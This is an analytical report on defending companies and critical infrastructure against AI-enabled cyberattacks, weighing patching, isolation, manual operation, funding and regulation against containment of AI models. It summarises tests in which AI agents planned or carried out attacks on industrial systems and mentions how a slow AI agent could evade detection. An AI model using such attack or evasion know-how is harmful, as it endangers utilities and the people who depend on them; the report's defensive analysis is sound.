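An example helps compare exposing fewer systems with patching faster. Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet, and developers announce five serious flaws a month, each affecting all 200. The company installs each patch 20 days after the flaw is announced, and attackers start exploiting the flaw two days after the announcement. Each flaw then leaves each system open to attack for 18 days, so the company accumulates 200 × 5 × 18 = 18,000 system-days of exposure a month.

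The company could take 150 systems off the internet or patch by day 5. The table also shows the results if attackers start a week before the patch is available, which is the average Mandiant reports.

| Policy | System-days, attacks from day 2 | System-days, attacks from day −7 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 systems, patched on day 20 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| 50 systems, patched on day 20 | 4,500 | 6,750 |
| 200 systems, patched on day 5 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
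| 50 systems, patched on day 5 | 750 | 3,000 |

Faster patching reduces exposure more when attackers need the patch to work out the flaw, and removing systems reduces it more when they already know the flaw. If attacks began on the same day as the patch, the two policies would each leave 5,000 system-days of exposure. A company that installed every patch immediately would still have 7,000 system-days of exposure to the zero-days, slightly more than if it had removed the 150 systems and kept patching slowly.

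Reducing the number of exposed systems also reduces the work of fast patching, which is a strong argument for the NCSC's order. If an organization cuts its exposed systems from 200 to 50, its staff have to make 250 urgent installations a month instead of 1,000, and they can update the other 150 systems on a normal schedule.

System-days are only a rough guide to the danger, because an attacker needs just one way in. Suppose each system-day carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in. If attacks begin on day 2, the company has an 83 per cent chance of at least one break-in a month before making any changes. This falls to 36 per cent with fewer systems, 26 per cent with faster patching and 7 per cent with both. But if cheap AI agents raised the chance per system-day to 1 in 1,000, even the company that did both would have a 53 per cent chance of a break-in each month, so it would have to expect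 intruders and limit what they could do.

In practice, a flaw usually affects only some systems, which would shrink all the totals without changing the comparison much. The 50 systems that must stay online may also be the most attractive targets, so the benefit of removing the other 150 may be smaller than it looks.

### Strengthening logins

An attacker with a working password doesn't need an exploit. The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible, and multi-factor authentication where not, especially for administrators and people who log in remotely. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone, but a criminal can still trick the user into typing the code into a fake website. A passkey is a secret stored on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so a criminal can't use a fake site to obtain a usable login.

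Better logins, such as passkeys, block the second step of the attack and make it harder to move between systems with stolen passwords. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Passkeys* notes that adopting them requires testing and extra spending, and that some software and older laptops don't support them yet. The firm also says a company's existing two-factor login may be good enough. A company with limited money should therefore start with accounts that still require only a password.

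Passkeys don't protect the keys that programs use to log in to each other, and AI agents are good at finding these keys. A company has to search its code and servers for them, delete those it no longer needs and replace the others regularly. This work is slow in a large company because changing a key can break any program that depends on it.

Attackers can also get around a strong login by deceiving people. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 11 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with phishing by phone. Some callers persuaded help desks to let them past multi-factor authentication. Others stole the tokens that keep a user logged in, which work without any further check. Limiting each account to the access its owner needs won't prevent this, but it reduces what an intruder can reach.

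### Separating parts of the network

In many companies, an intruder who takes over one laptop can reach almost every other machine. Separating the network means allowing only the connections people need, so that a computer in the sales department can't contact the payroll database. This obstructs the third step of the attack, in which the intruder looks for something more valuable. It also gives some protection against zero-days, because the intruder may need a second flaw to get further.

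AI has made network separation a less reliable barrier, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through the separated network on AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. But separation still gives a company's defenders time and more chances to notice an intruder.

The work is tedious because staff have to find out which programs communicate with each other, often without documentation, and every wrong guess stops something from working. A company that can't do this everywhere should start with the systems that control many others. Kutscher singles out the software that runs virtual computers. One physical server may host dozens of them, and an attacker who encrypts its storage can disable them all at once.

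### Detecting intruders

Detection matters more when attacks are fast, and AI-run attacks are very fast. The FBI has seen intruders get privileged access in under three hours. A security team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76 per cent of the week, so most attacks of that length would be over before anyone came in. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees. Smaller companies usually pay an outside firm to monitor their systems.

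Companies still need to get much better at detecting intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, an improvement from 43 per cent. Both figures cover only companies with a break-in serious enough to need investigation, so they leave out attacks that someone stopped early.

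Minor alerts also deserve more attention than they used to get. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands the access to another, which deploys ransomware. The median time before the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A routine alert about malicious software may therefore be the last warning before an attacker encrypts the company's files.

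No person can react in 22 seconds, so companies need some automatic responses. A simple rule can disconnect a laptop that starts scanning the network. But a false alarm cuts off someone who is working, and if the rule applies to servers, it can interrupt the whole business. David Chismon of the NCSC says AI agents that defend a network by themselves aren't yet mature enough to rely on, so he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

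### Isolation and recovery

The European Commission's experience shows that an attack can cause lengthy disruption even when defenders notice it. The Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution. An official told Politico that the attackers had used ARTEX. According to Martin, the services disrupted for more than ten days included payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that most of the affected services were working again by 19 November.

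The Commission said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, and knew of no ransom demand. It had not finished investigating, so it may still discover more. It is also unclear how much of the disruption the attackers caused and how much came from the Commission's decision to shut services down. If the shutdown prevented a larger theft, it was worth ten days of late payments.

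Isolation limits the damage at the last step of an attack, but it always disrupts work. Companies can reduce the disruption by deciding in advance which services they can do without, who has the authority to disconnect them and how employees will work in the meantime. For example, a payroll department could keep a copy of last month's payments to repeat if the system goes down.

Recovery depends mainly on backups. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that deliberately attack backup systems and delete copies from cloud storage, leaving the victim to pay the ransom or rebuild everything. Cisco Talos mentions a hacker who wiped Romania's entire land registry database after failing to extort money. Property transactions stopped across the country because notaries could no longer authenticate sales.

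Backups need protection from an intruder who attacks the original data. Kutscher recommends storage that nobody can alter or delete for a set period, and separate logins for the backup system, so that a stolen administrator's account doesn't give access to both. The company also has to practise restoring the data. Otherwise it may discover during an attack that the copies are incomplete, or that restoring them takes three weeks. Storage and rehearsals cost money every year and can't retrieve stolen data, but they help against every kind of destructive attack, including one that begins with a previously unknown flaw.

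### What basic measures miss

Many security professionals think that familiar methods can deal with most of the danger from AI. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several, including Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who think the more apocalyptic predictions ignore this. The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which supports their view, at least for the attacks of autumn 2026.

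Zero-days are the clearest gap in enterprises' preparation. AI models now find flaws much faster than before, and a criminal who discovers one has no reason to report it. Taking systems offline protects only those that don't need to be public. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume that attackers will compromise them, and to have monitoring and a response plan ready.

Basic measures also give limited protection against attacks through a supplier. A company that patches everything may still give a software firm permanent access to its data. Mandiant found attackers stealing keys and tokens from such firms and using them to enter customers' systems. Customers can limit each supplier's access, but they can't make the supplier patch its own servers.

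Stealth may become the biggest problem. The NCSC cautioned that attack frameworks might not stay easy to detect if future ones "prioritise stealth". Spies already work this way. In the espionage cases and North Korean worker schemes that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intrusion went undiscovered for 122 days. Intruders using a malicious program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days on devices that ordinary security software can't monitor. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't find out how such an intruder got in.

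An AI agent could wait longer between steps than a human spy at much lower cost, because a person has to be paid for the time and an idle agent costs almost nothing. An agent that made ten requests a day instead of ten thousand would be far harder to pick out from normal traffic. But it would also lose the speed that makes today's attacks so hard to respond to, and a company that patched quickly and replaced its keys often might cut off its access before it had finished searching.

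## Preparation in critical infrastructure

Much of the advice to companies assumes that they can install an update, restart the machine and restore a backup if something breaks. Waterworks, power stations and hospitals often can't do that with their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Many of these are programmable logic controllers, small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off.

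### How control systems differ from office computers

An industrial controller may stay in use for decades because the machine it belongs to lasts that long, whereas a company replaces its laptops every few years. The controller's maker may have stopped writing patches or gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, the operator may have to stop the process to install it, and engineers then have to check that the machine still behaves safely. Testing is also risky. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

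An intruder in a control network can also damage machinery or hurt people. Engineers have long used physical limits to guard against faulty controllers, and these limits also work against hackers. A relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of the computer's commands. A dosing pump that is too small to add a dangerous amount of a chemical cannot do so even if an attacker uses AI to take control of it.

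Staff also need to see what the equipment is doing. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, describes attacks in which defenders focused on the controllers and overlooked the systems that operators use to watch and manage the process. An operator who can't trust what the screen shows may have to stop a plant that is working properly.

Some attackers need neither AI nor an exploit to attack industrial systems. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, probably linked to Iran, that has attacked controllers in American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group reached the controllers over the internet using the manufacturer's own configuration software. Disconnecting them from the internet would have stopped this group, but restricting AI models would not have.

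Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that in August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, and called this "an active threat". The agencies mostly described hackers searching for targets and developing tools, so the warning is better evidence of intent than of damage.

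### The October 2026 tests

Breaking into a plant is often easier than knowing what to do there. Two plants that treat water in the same way may have different pumps, controllers and safety limits. An August article in Help Net Security argued that attackers' ignorance of such details still protected industry. Two tests published in October suggest that AI models can supply much of the missing knowledge.

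The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin reports these success rates:

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best of the ten | Roughly 90% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
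| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best open-weight model did better than some frontier models but far worse than the top three. If open-weight models lag here by about as much as they do in hacking generally, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the top three within months. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody can use the results to estimate a date. The low scores of some frontier models are also hard to interpret, since a model can fail because it lacks the skill or because it refuses the task.

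Frenos tested only planning. A plan can look right on paper and still fail because a valve sticks or someone rewired a panel years ago without updating the drawings. The researchers also gave the models information that a real attacker would have to find. But they used simple supporting software, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better set-up could have raised the scores.

Booz Allen tested whether models could also carry out attacks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in the company's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they needed just over 16 minutes to reach the industrial control network. A laboratory lacks the operators of a working utility, who might notice a pump behaving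 strangely and switch it to manual control. Both companies also sell security services.

AISI has no products to sell, and its results support the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, the newest from February 2026, on an attack against a corporate network and a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the researchers multiplied the models' computing budget by the same factor, and they observed no plateau. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by spending more on computing. Mythos Preview, a newer model, later completed the industrial attack.

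### Removing connections

The biggest improvement an operator can make quickly is to take its controllers off the internet. The next step is to limit remote access for suppliers, who often keep a permanent connection so that they can fix faults without travelling. The operator can keep this connection off except when it has asked for help. Repairs will then take longer to start, and a supplier may charge more for a visit.

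Separating the control network from the office network is harder. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, found ransomware on its business computers in May 2021. It shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, although there was no evidence that the criminals had reached the controls. If a company can't safely run its equipment without its office systems, an attack on those systems can stop the equipment too.

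The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency, published a guide to this problem with international partners in July. It defines separation as having independent equipment, and isolation as the ability to disconnect and keep working. Two networks can look separate in a diagram but share a login server, a clock signal or a backup system. Cutting the link between them may then stop the control network, so the agency tells operators to find and remove these dependencies first.

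The guide's example of an isolation plan is for an imaginary electricity transmission company, which disconnects in stages as the danger grows:

1. Staff working from home lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access too, and have to go to the equipment.
3. The company cuts all connections between office and control networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections between its control networks and those of other utilities.
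5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage, so a night-shift engineer doesn't have to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a blackout. The guide also recommends that operators test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss a dependency.

Isolation has its own risks. Disconnected systems miss patches, and outside specialists can no longer monitor them. Staff carry files in on USB sticks, which can bring in malicious software. Some operators, such as a water company with pumping stations spread across a county, can't disconnect completely. The guide advises them to encrypt the links they must keep and to be able to rebuild their systems quickly.

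This work is part of CI Fortify, a programme that began with the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025). CISA started an American version in May 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). It asks operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network" (quoted by Cybersecurity Dive). It also asks them to plan to keep working in isolation for weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

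### Manual operation and recovery

Few operators could do that today. In a SANS survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Many of the others could presumably keep part of their service going. But the share across all operators may be lower than 15 per cent, because people who answer a security survey probably work for better-prepared organisations than those who don't.

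Manual operation has maintained or restored service in real attacks. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Workers drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. In late 2023, hackers targeting Israeli-made equipment attacked a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff switched to manual control and kept the water flowing. The same kind of attack on a small water scheme in western Ireland left about 180 homes without water for two days.

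The Ukrainian workers knew how to operate the breakers by hand because they still did it regularly. A newer plant may have no hand controls, or it may have them but only one employee, near retirement, who remembers how to use them. In a hospital, manual operation means paper charts and runners carrying blood test results. This slows everything down, so the hospital also has to decide which appointments to cancel.

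A utility that loses a controller needs a replacement, a clean copy of its program and someone who can install both. A spare controller is fairly cheap, but a large transformer can take years to arrive, so electricity companies share some spare transformers. A replacement controller may have the same flaw as the original, so it should stay disconnected until someone has dealt with the flaw.

Utilities also lend each other staff and equipment, an arrangement called mutual aid. This works well after a storm because storms hit only some areas. Cheap AI agents could attack many utilities at once, and neighbouring utilities might then need their own staff. The Australian guide warns that operators in a crisis will compete for suppliers, security specialists, fuel and chemicals. A utility should therefore have at least one partner that is far away or uses different equipment.

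Essential services also depend on each other. Water pumps need electricity, some power stations need water for cooling, and the engineers restarting both need working phones. The Australian guide tells each operator to identify its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and to set a target for what they must receive. How long each customer can wait matters as much as how important it is. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for three days but enough stored water for only one. Restoring its water comes first, so the electricity company may have to reconnect the pumping station before the hospital.

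### A small water utility

Many American water utilities are tiny. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) quotes James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former official, who describes local facilities with about 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time".

A hypothetical utility of this kind has 8,000 customers, including a hospital. Five of its 12 employees can run the plant, and its tank holds one day's supply of treated water.

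On a Monday the utility receives an alert that names its brand of controller. The employee who looks after the computers finds a modem that the supplier installed for remote repairs, and unplugs it. That afternoon the employee changes the default passwords, copies the controller's program to a drive kept in a safe, and prints the emergency plan and phone numbers. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from WaterISAC, an organisation that shares security information among water utilities, recommends keeping isolation plans on paper.

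Three weeks later an attacker gets in anyway, through an office computer. The following week might go like this:

- **Day 1.** Residents complain of low pressure while the screen shows a full tank. An operator reads the gauge on the tank, finds it half empty, disconnects the control network and starts the pumps by hand. The manager calls the hospital, the state regulator and the FBI, and asks residents to use less water.
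- **Days 2 and 3.** Two people are on duty at all times, one at the wells and one at the treatment building. They test the chlorine by hand every few hours and write down the results.
- **Days 4 and 5.** A neighbouring utility sends three operators. The supplier installs the spare controller and loads the program from the safe.
- **Days 6 and 7.** The new controller runs the pumps while operators compare its readings with the gauges. The office connection and the supplier's modem stay off until investigators know how the attacker got in.

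The tank gives the utility time to react. If it has 12 hours of water left at normal use, residents can make that last 18 hours by cutting their use by a third. A town without storage would have almost no time to react.

Staffing is the next limit. Keeping two people on duty for a week takes 336 staff hours, or 67 hours for each of the five qualified operators. They might manage that once if nobody fell ill and no pipes burst. Borrowing three operators from neighbouring utilities would reduce this to 42 hours each, which they could keep up for much longer. Training three more of the utility's own employees would have the same effect, and would help even if the neighbouring utilities were also under attack.

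| Time available | What the utility can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Unplug remote access, change default passwords, copy the controller's program, print the plan | Someone has to read the alert |
| Months | Train staff in manual operation, rehearse it for a day, buy a spare controller, sign a mutual aid agreement, separate the office and control networks | Staff time and a modest budget |
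| Years | Replace old controllers, build more storage, fit pumps with safe physical limits | Large sums of money and planned shutdowns |

A utility that started preparing when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could have done much of the work in the second row before attackers had a comparable model. It could barely have started on the third row, so a delay of a few months does little to protect old equipment unless it prompts someone to order the replacement.

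A rehearsal is probably the best value of the measures in the table. The utility can run its system by hand for eight hours on a quiet day, with the automatic controls ready to take over. It will learn whether the valves still turn and whether the paper instructions match the pipes.

### Who pays

Security costs small utilities more per customer, because some of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the town. If the imaginary utility's 8,000 customers live in 3,200 households, a $100,000 project costs each household about $31. A city a hundred times as large could spend ten times as much and charge each household about $3. The utility also doesn't pay for all the harm a failure causes. If the hospital has to close, its patients suffer, but the utility loses little money. Both facts are reasons to spend public money on small utilities' security.

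NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. It says that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, quotes Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as blaming vulnerabilities "that have been tolerated for far too long".

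The forecast is consistent with an existing trend. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75 per cent of them to foreign states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Because restrictions on AI models do little to delay spy agencies, defence matters more in critical infrastructure than in most of the economy.

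Even if critical infrastructure runs on cheap technology, it is still unclear who should pay for something better. In England and Wales, a regulator limits what water companies can charge, so they can pass the cost of new control systems on to customers only if the regulator allows it. Hospitals would have to take the money from other parts of their budgets or get more from the government.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has a plan for the United States. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* makes several proposals that bear on infrastructure:

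- Congress should require organisations to look for vulnerabilities and patch them, or at least give them strong incentives to do so.
- It should pay for work at local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects.
- Technology companies should form a coalition that gives weaker organisations tools, money and experts.
- A new federally funded research centre should collect data on break-ins and publish trends every quarter.

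Unlike most of the others, the last proposal would help measure progress. CSIS puts most of its hope in AI that monitors networks and repairs flaws quickly, but concedes that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings, and that utilities will need some custom solutions.

AI can also help utilities by re-creating attacks for defenders to study. Anthropic describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to do this on a model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. This is one of the few measured improvements in the field, but it is an improvement in the speed of testing, and no real plant became safer as a result.

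### CISA's shrinking help

CISA is the agency American utilities would normally turn to. It shares warnings, runs sensors on some operators' networks and has offered free security checks, but it has lost about a third of its workforce since President Trump returned to office. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people and reports plans to hire 300.

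Congress has resisted the largest cuts. These are the totals according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, AFCEA, an association of defence and technology professionals, and CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*:

| Budget for CISA | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | About $2.87 billion |
| 2026, Trump's request | About $2.37 billion |
| 2026, Congress's bill | $2.6 billion |
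| 2027, Trump's request | $2.49 billion |
| 2027, House Republicans' draft | $2.4 billion |

The 2027 request is about $385 million smaller than the 2025 budget. The Stimson Center puts the cut at $700 million, probably because it leaves out money for work that CISA would take over from another office. Timing also adds to the confusion, because Trump sent the request to Congress on 3 April, 27 days before the 2026 budget became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). In early December CISA was running on temporary funding that was due to expire on 11 December.

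In late August CISA ended six kinds of free assessment for infrastructure operators. The agency called the assessments redundant, but Tatyana Bolton of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, said that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The 2027 budget request would also cut spending on the network sensors by 75 per cent. CISA says better technology will make the sensors cheaper, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

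There are some signs of rebuilding. The 2026 bill included $20 million to fill critical posts, and the wider spending agreement extended cybersecurity grant programmes, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). In October CISA began a yearlong review of its services, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). That is slow when new models arrive every few months. Healey argues in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* (2026) that something better must replace the free assessments. A large power company can buy an assessment elsewhere, but the 12-person water utility probably can't.

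### Who can compel

CI Fortify is voluntary, and CISA can't order a water utility to follow it. But Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* predicts that it will be hard to ignore after an incident. A court or regulator might ask why an operator had no isolation plan when the government had recommended one.

CSIS calls American rules a patchwork across 16 sectors. Operators of the main electricity grid must meet detailed security standards and can face heavy fines if they don't. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and prepare an emergency plan every five years, but the law doesn't set a specific standard of protection. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Several states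 and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months.

Britain and the European Union have broader laws that cover energy, transport, health and water together, and their regulators can fine operators for poor security.

| | Main duties | Largest fines | The 8,000-customer water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vary by sector: strict for the main grid, mostly planning for water | Vary by sector | Must assess risks and write a plan |
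| United Kingdom (2018 regulations) | Take proportionate security measures, limit disruption, report serious incidents within 72 hours | £17 million | Exempt, because the water rules start at 200,000 people |
| European Union (NIS2 directive) | Manage risks, including backups, recovery and suppliers; give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Usually exempt, unless its government singles it out |

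The European directive has the most demanding written requirements, and it makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing the measures. But each member state has to write it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill to extend its rules to data centres, important suppliers and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Covering suppliers would close one of the gaps that operators can't close themselves, since a utility has little power over its suppliers.

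Both European systems mostly leave out small operators because compliance could overwhelm them. American law covers more of them but requires little beyond documents. A legal duty without funding might lead a small utility to hire a consultant to write a plan that nobody rehearses. Governments could instead pay for the work in the "months" row of the table above and, in return, require each utility to report how many hours it last ran by hand and how long it took to restore a controller from a backup. Both numbers are easy to record, and a regulator could track them from year to year.

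## The case for putting containment first

Hospitals and utilities need years for some of their preparations, while attackers have been getting models roughly equal to the leading ones within months. Supporters of containment conclude that governments should concentrate on keeping the most dangerous AI out of attackers' hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the clearest programme of this kind. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

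In 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett and Senator Adam Schiff both proposed requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. This is a form of containment, though a person can support it and still think preparedness should come first.

### The nonproliferation programme

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on deterrence between superpowers, rather than trying to keep powerful AI from China. Each country would be ready to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate it. They see a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies but cooperated on nuclear, chemical and biological arms because both feared losing control of them.

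They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it has military uses, and limit it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI that can attack critical infrastructure needs limits, and they propose three sets of barriers.

"Compute security" means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. A seller would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and the owner would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still in place. The chips could check their own location by measuring how long signals took to arrive from several known places. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then switch itself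 off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

"Information security" means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft. AI companies would vet their staff and give access to the weights only to people who need it, to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the best spy agencies would take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese citizens who work at American AI companies. They worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because terrorists can download published weights. They suggest an international ban on publishing models above certain levels of ability. They give expert-level skill in virology as an example of such a level, but they don't propose one for hacking.

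"AI security" covers the safeguards on models that the public can use. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check customers' identities. No single layer has to be perfect, since a request that gets past one may fail at the next. Governments would run compulsory tests of the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could keep up with such a fast-moving field. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause major harm.

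Governments have adopted only parts of this programme, such as export controls on chips, so the full programme is untested. But those parts look weaker against hackers than against makers of biological weapons, who also need materials and a laboratory. Chip controls do little to stop a criminal from running a model that already exists, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The programme would therefore need a ban on publishing models that are good at hacking, and China would have to enforce it too.

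Even if the programme has gaps, preparing first may be worse. Supporters of containment can raise seven objections to it.

### Too little time to adapt

Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise "patch lag", the time software stays in use without the security updates it needs. Google's Chrome browser has little patch lag because it gets frequent updates, but in critical infrastructure the lag can last decades. They doubt that money alone can give defenders an advantage, and cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. It cost a great deal and never produced a reliable shield.

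The adaptation buffer is much shorter than such delays. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its old scanners and works at a steady pace. It will replace 8 per cent of them in a buffer of five months, or 13 per cent if a barrier adds three months.

Supporters of preparedness can reply that the hospital has other ways to adapt besides replacing the scanners. It may be able to disconnect them from the internet in a day and rehearse working without them within a month. This reply is convincing for most old equipment, but not for machines that have to stay connected and that nobody can patch. A short delay doesn't help much with those machines either. Containment would have to last several years to help, and no company or government has kept a hacking capability scarce for that long since Mythos. A delay of a few months can be enough for browsers and other software that updates quickly.

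Slowing the development of AI itself would give everyone more time. A commenter on Toner's essay asked why governments shouldn't try this, since society doesn't have to adapt at the same exponential pace as the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues favour containment but are sceptical of a voluntary pause. Armed forces want AI that can hack, and without a way to verify compliance with a treaty, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

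### Attackers may gain first

Preparing first is a poor strategy if each advance in AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how AI might change each one. These are the defenders' advantages:

| Defenders' advantage | What AI might change |
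|---|---|
| They design and configure the network | Expert AI could help small organisations do this as well as large ones |
| They can limit the damage in advance | AI can identify risks, but automation may remove manual controls |
| They can watch everything on their network | AI can examine more alerts, but attackers may deceive it |
| They can use as much computing power as they can afford | They can run larger models than an intruder who is trying to hide |
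| An attacker has to get past several defences | AI can add defences, but can also multiply attacks |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | AI could add to the numbers on both sides |
| Attacks take time to prepare | AI could shorten the preparation |
| Attackers risk retaliation | AI could make attackers easier or harder to identify |
| Attacking is usually illegal | Little direct change |

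And these are the attackers' advantages:

| Attackers' advantage | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| They need only one success | More attempts mean more chances to succeed |
| They choose the victim | AI could create more targets, or protect the easy ones |
| They choose the moment | Both sides could react faster, and defenders have more room to improve |
| They choose what to steal or damage | An AI agent could decide this after getting in |
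| Their targets are easy to find | AI could help defenders find the attackers |
| Defenders have to keep systems running | AI could test updates, though some still need a restart |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Faster technology helps attackers more if approvals stay slow |
| Many programs contain the same mistake | AI could repeat the mistake, or vary the code |
| Many systems depend on a few components | AI could add complexity, or find the weak points |

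Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help, and describes the assessments, which predate Mythos, as preliminary. Still, the tables suggest why attackers might gain sooner. A criminal can benefit from a better model the day it becomes available, while many of the defenders' gains require an organisation to buy a tool, test it and let it change important systems.

Lohn illustrates the attacker's need for only one success by imagining two AI agents. The defender's agent finds and deals with a million possible ways into a system, while the attacker's weaker agent finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if one of the thousand is missing from the defender's list. If both agents find weaknesses at random and the defender has fixed 99.9 per cent of them, the chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand works is

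1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The defender would have to fix 99.999 per cent to reduce this to about 1 per cent. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one can find, the attacker cannot succeed without an equally good model. A head start would then be very valuable, provided defenders used it to fix what they found.

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026), David Chismon explained why he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon thinks attackers' work suits AI agents because it has a clear measure of success. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying until it works. A defender's agent may get no such signal, because a quiet network could still have an intruder in it.

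Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a faulty patch can cut off a company's remote access, and a badly written firewall rule can stop part of the business. Someone therefore has to approve the agent's actions and take responsibility for them. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports. Before automating anything else, a company should consider how much the action would affect, how predictable it is and whether staff could reverse it.

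Chismon's judgement supports one premise of the case for containment, but his advice is about preparedness. He wants organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means while researchers work on automated defence, including his agency's Cyber Shield.

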